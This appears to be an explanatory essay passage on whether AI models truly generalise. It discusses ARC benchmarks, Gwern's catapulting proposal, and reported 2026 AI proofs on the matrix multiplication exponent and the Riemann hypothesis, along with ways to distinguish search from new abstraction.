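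People do well on ARC without special training. Solim LeGris and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the average adult solves about 64% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, more than any of the small networks did. People also learn language from far less data than models do. Children hear perhaps 100 million words by age 13, whereas Chinchilla trained on 14,000 times as many tokens.

Sutskever called this gap in generalisation a fundamental problem in his November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever thinks the second student will probably have the better career and that today's models are like the first, a view close to the accumulation account.

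One reply is that people don't start from nothing, because evolution has prepared their brains. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us, and people still learn them quickly. He concludes that people have a better way of learning than models do, and he doubts that scaling models up a hundredfold would transform their abilities without new research.

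In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. Once a game begins, it learns the rules more efficiently than most people. Sutskever could answer that the action count ignores the experience the model needed in pretraining. Chollet's definition requires us to include that experience, but we would also have to include a person's years of seeing and handling objects, and there is no agreed way to compare the two. The result weakens the claim that models cannot generalise from a few examples, but it doesn't explain why their training is inefficient.

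In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024, revised June 2026), Gwern proposes a way to close the gap. The argument starts from two sources of error. Bias is the systematic error that remains after averaging over many possible training sets, and variance is the error from sensitivity to the particular examples in one set. Gwern suggests that language models mainly minimise variance while brains mainly minimise bias, and that brains do this by having far more connections than their experience seems to require.

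Gwern would therefore train networks with trillions of parameters on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, using very high learning rates for relatively few steps. The large adjustments these rates produce might "catapult" a network out of solutions that depend on memorised details and into one that generalises. The network would perform poorly until near the end of training and would remember little of its data. Gwern thinks this resembles people, who forget most of what they read but can often apply the ideas. He also expects such networks to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network.

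Gwern rates the proposal "unlikely" to be correct, but gives it the highest score for importance. Grokking offers some support, since small networks can replace memorised answers with a rule if training continues under the right conditions. Vegesna and colleagues provide further support with their finding that the best model for a limited amount of text is very large and needs strong weight decay. The results for TRM count against the proposal, because extra layers made it generalise worse. But Jolicoeur-Martineau used tiny networks and a low learning rate, so this was not a test of Gwern's method.

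A more basic difficulty is that a small dataset contains fewer exceptions to any shortcut. A huge network might abandon memorised answers and still settle on a compact rule that is wrong, such as addition modulo 2,000. Gwern requires varied data in order to produce true generalisation, but nobody knows how much variety that would take. He suggests starting with arithmetic and classifying small images, using hard and adversarial examples. For arithmetic, the clearest success would be a network that learned from short sums and could add much longer ones, when an ordinary network trained on the same sums could not.

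## What AI proofs of open problems show

Adding long numbers can show whether a network has found a rule that people already know. An open problem in mathematics is a harder test because nobody knows the answer, so the model cannot have copied a proof. If it writes its proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, a computer can check every step. Conceptual compression should also help in mathematics, because a good mathematician does "more with less" in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, explaining many facts with few ideas.

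By late 2026, models had reached the prediction losses that Pachocki associates with solving open problems, but a model's loss doesn't show how it solves them. A model might try many arguments until a checker accepts one, combine ideas that people already had, or form a new idea.

Some problems described as open have forgotten solutions. On Thomas Bloom's online list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 entries changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but according to Quanta Magazine (2026), some of those solutions were years old. A forgotten solution is almost impossible for the problems behind the two most prominent results of 2026, the Riemann hypothesis and the exponent of matrix multiplication, because specialists had worked on both for decades.

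### An exponent of exactly 9/4

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The textbook method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, so doubling n multiplies the work by 8. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can be blocks of a larger matrix, so a program can repeat the method on smaller and smaller blocks, and doubling n then multiplies the work by only about 7. In general, a method that multiplies v × v matrices with r multiplications takes about n to the power log_v r operations when applied this way. Strassen's exponent is log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

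The best possible methods for multiplying two n × n matrices take roughly n^ω steps, where ω is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. By 2024, researchers had shown that ω is at most about 2.371, and many expected it to be 2. OpenAI's AI proved in October 2026 that ω is at most 9/4, and in November that it is exactly 9/4. With the best possible methods, doubling a large n therefore makes the work about 4.76 times as large, rather than 4 times as large, as it would be if ω were 2.

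The proof of the upper limit begins with identities for multiplying polynomials. It then uses the asymptotic spectrum, Strassen's 1980s theory for comparing calculations by assigning numbers to them. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a central ingredient of the proof as a principle for separating blocks of a calculation that share a factor. The paper then derives the 9/4 limit another way, combining OpenAI's polynomial identities with a variant of a 1990 method by Coppersmith and Winograd and a simple case of a 1981 inequality by Schönhage.

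OpenAI's argument established the limit without giving an explicit algorithm. Rafael Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) supplies one by extending one of OpenAI's identities and building block methods with exponents as close to 9/4 as desired. A method for 16 × 16 blocks would have an exponent of exactly 9/4 if it used 512 products, whereas the textbook method uses 4,096.

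Mathematicians needed only weeks to rebuild the proof, largely from tools more than 30 years old. This suggests that the main thing missing was the right combination of those tools, although a simple proof is much easier to find once someone has shown that one exists.

Proving the lower limit required different ideas. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) proved in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that the polynomial identities behind the upper limit cannot improve on 9/4, but left open whether another method could. Earlier lower limits had shown only that the number of products must exceed a constant multiple of n², such as 2.5n², which does not affect the exponent.

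Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines how OpenAI's proof closes the gap:

1. Suppose that some algorithm beats 9/4 by a fixed margin.
2. It could then repeatedly shrink certain networks that check whether all the words in a list are different.
3. A separate theorem sets a minimum cost for these networks.
4. Enough shrinking would take the cost below that minimum, so no such algorithm exists.

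The proof carries out the second step by assigning each calculation a "price" that behaves like a distance. The three indices that matrix multiplication shares form a triangle, and the critical arrangement is a tripod with three equal arms, which gives the ratio 9/4. This is a better candidate for a new abstraction than the upper limit, because it turns a question about counting multiplications into one about geometry, and no earlier method had come close. But when Maier wrote, no specialist had publicly assessed the proof or said which of its ideas have precedents.

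### New devices and borrowed ones

The upper limit came from a much larger collection that OpenAI released on 6 October, covering 372 groups of related problems. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 of the most prominent groups for lemmas, constructions and proof methods that had no precedent.

One of the most common patterns was to apply an established method in a new setting. For example, the proof that Thompson's group F, a much-studied infinite group, is not "amenable" relies on a 1983 theorem about functions with no approximate fixed points. Xie found no precedent for using the theorem this way. The matrix multiplication proof also follows a template from a 2026 paper by Alman and Li, but does not cite the paper.

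Xie classed other devices as new, including a lemma about logical circuits that rewrites a complicated formula as a weighted sum of simpler ones. OpenAI's AI used it for circuits with three layers. Xie then combined it with standard techniques to prove a limit for circuits with any fixed number of layers. A device's usefulness on a problem other than the one it came from is better evidence of a useful abstraction than its being classed as new.

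Those labels came from AI readings of each proof and a literature search, so a device would look newer than it is if the search missed a precedent. Xie found no new foundational theory in the 38 groups, meaning nothing on the scale of the frameworks that have reorganised whole fields of mathematics.

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a striking case of borrowing. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a curved space with a related object from another field, the study of long-run averages. He found this trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". Krakauer and colleagues' example of the inverse square law is similar, since one idea explains things in unrelated fields. It is hard to see how a model that stored only narrow patterns could recombine ideas in this way,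 but the abstraction came from Sauer.

### One theorem at three lengths

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

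OpenAI's October collection included a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Xie traces part of that proof to a theory from 1977. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. He published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no conventional paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the code is probably longer than all the Lean that people have ever written.

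Five days later Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version in two editions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the theorem statements are identical to the originals and that both the original and the compact edition passed every check.

| Version | Lines of Lean | Length relative to the compact edition |
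|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 224 |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 4 |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 1 |

The length of a proof sets only an upper limit on how much it contains, as the number of parameters does for a network. The number of ideas needed to prove the theorem did not fall 224-fold in five days, and even the two new editions differ fourfold in length.

Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page draft written with AI help, gives a better idea of the structure. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality about a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that follow from published theorems. It then reduces the main inequality to 13 further statements, none of which it proves outright. This makes 16 main parts, though each could require several ideas. The Lean proof also depends partly on known mathematics, and the guide lists the published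 results it uses.

It is unclear how many of the new ideas were Claude's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, asks how much Alpöge mattered to the result. The proof's central inequality could be Alpöge's, Claude's or joint work, and the Lean code cannot show which.

### How definitions shorten proofs

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, propose a way to measure how much a piece of mathematics relies on compact ideas. They studied MathLib, a library of about 460,000 definitions, lemmas and theorems that people have written in Lean. The wrapped length of an item is the number of tokens in its text, which can refer to other items by name. Its unwrapped length is the number of basic symbols left after replacing every name by its definition, then every name in those definitions, and so on:

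|u| = Σ wᵢ |vᵢ|

Here item u refers wᵢ times to item vᵢ, and a basic symbol has length 1. An item's depth is the number of layers of definitions beneath it. If each definition refers twice to the one below it, every wrapped length is 2, but the unwrapped length doubles with each layer and exceeds a thousand after ten layers.

MathLib follows a similar pattern. Unwrapped length roughly doubles with each layer, while median wrapped length mostly stays between 50 and 120 tokens up to a depth of about 300. The longest item, a theorem in algebraic geometry, would take about 10¹⁰⁴ basic symbols to write out in full. No person or computer could handle it in that form, so definitions make such mathematics possible.

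Aksenov and colleagues compare two simple models to explain this. In the first, only the number of each symbol matters, as when someone writes a number as a row of ones. Names for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 are enough to write any number below a million with at most 54 symbols. In the second, the order of the symbols also matters, as in a formal proof. There are so many possible strings that a modest list of names can shorten some of them only by a constant factor. MathLib fits the first model much better, even though proofs are ordered strings. Aksenov and colleagues conclude that the mathematics people value is a tiny, unusually compressible part of everything that follows from the axioms.

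An AI that searched without regard to human concepts could find proofs outside this part. For instance, a typical statement that a large logical formula has no solution probably has no short proof, no matter how clever the definitions are. The Riemann proof could also have had no short version, but it was shortened by a factor of 224.

This removable length could have been repetition that better lemmas eliminated, or steps the proof never needed. Comparing the unwrapped lengths of the two versions would help to distinguish these. If the lengths are about the same, the saving came from better use of definitions and lemmas. If the compact version is also much shorter when unwrapped, the underlying argument became simpler.

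Aksenov and colleagues also suggest measuring how interesting a theorem is by dividing the length of its proof by the length of its statement. Rewriting the Riemann proof reduced this ratio 224-fold, measured in lines, so a high ratio can indicate a clumsy proof rather than a deep theorem.

The measure takes the definitions as given, but much of a mathematician's work is choosing them. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis describes one of his theorems that took only a few pages to prove "once you get the preliminaries right". Aksenov and colleagues leave open whether an AI can propose good definitions efficiently enough to guide its exploration.

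### Could broad search explain the results?

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In mid-2025 the headline news had been that models matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

If AI succeeded mainly by searching, counterexamples should be especially common among its results, because one example is enough to refute a general claim. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October collection, or 21%. Most of the results were general proofs, but it is hard to say whether 21% is high without a comparable figure for human results. AI's counterexamples also don't always come from testing cases one by one. Xie describes two constructions that involve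 numbers such as 2²¹⁷, which are far too large for a program to count up to.

The amount of computation used was also too small for blind search to have found these proofs. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result in the October collection took between 1 million and 20 million tokens on average. If a written proof takes 20,000 tokens, 20 million tokens are enough for 1,000 complete attempts, which can find a proof of about 10 bits in the sense used for program search above. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and solved 372, or one in 11, so choosing among problems adds another 3 or 4 bits. Specifying a 20,000-token proof without prior knowledge would take far more than 14 bits, so nearly all the information had to come from what the model had already learned about which steps to try.

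A checker can make search much more efficient if it tests each step separately. Suppose a proof requires 1,000 choices with ten options each. Guessing the whole proof at once would take up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, but testing each choice before moving to the next would take at most 10,000. Real proofs rarely allow this, because a valid step can still lead nowhere. A checker doesn't identify which valid steps are promising, which is the harder part.

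OpenAI's success rate also shows that the AI failed on some of the problems it tried, so people might suspect that it solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

### Research without a checker

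Yudkowsky also expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively. Much research can't be tested this way, because no program can check whether a question was worth asking or whether an explanation is the right one.

Success in checkable mathematics doesn't show how well models would do in open-ended research, where they may do worse. A failed proof check forces a model to try again, but without a check it might stop at its first attempt or reuse a familiar idea that doesn't fit. Alpöge, a number theorist, may also have supplied judgement that no checker could, such as which approaches to pursue.

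### Telling the readings apart

The evidence so far favours the view that the models recombine existing ideas, using search and checking to correct mistakes. Blind search would need far more attempts than OpenAI's models made, and specialists can trace much of the October work to known tools. It is plausible that the models formed new abstractions in a few cases, such as the circuit lemma and the geometry behind the lower limit of 9/4, but this is harder to establish.

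Developers could measure how much success depends on search by giving a model the same unsolved problems with and without a checker, and varying the number of attempts. If success depends mainly on search, it should be rare on the first attempt and fall sharply without the checker. Full records of the models' reasoning would also help, but according to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its October proofs.

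Researchers could test whether a model can form an abstraction that people already have by removing that abstraction from the training data. For instance, they could train a model on mathematics without any mention of the asymptotic spectrum or its consequences, then ask it for a better bound on matrix multiplication. A model that only recombines known ideas should do much worse, while one that forms abstractions might invent something equivalent. Training a frontier model for this would be very expensive, and removing every trace of an idea is difficult, so a smaller model and a more obscure idea would be a better start.

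Aksenov and colleagues' measure could provide an easier test for ideas that are new to everyone. Researchers could add the definitions and lemmas from AI proofs to MathLib and see how much they shorten other proofs. If a definition takes 500 tokens and saves 20 each time someone uses it, the savings equal its length after 25 uses. A definition that shortens proofs across unrelated fields is more likely to be a real abstraction than one that shortens only the original proof, which may just be a convenient abbreviation. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to find many new uses for the "clever new ideas" in the October papers once they understand them. Researchers would learn more about the models themselves if one of them reused its own new idea on a distant problem without a person pointing out the connection.
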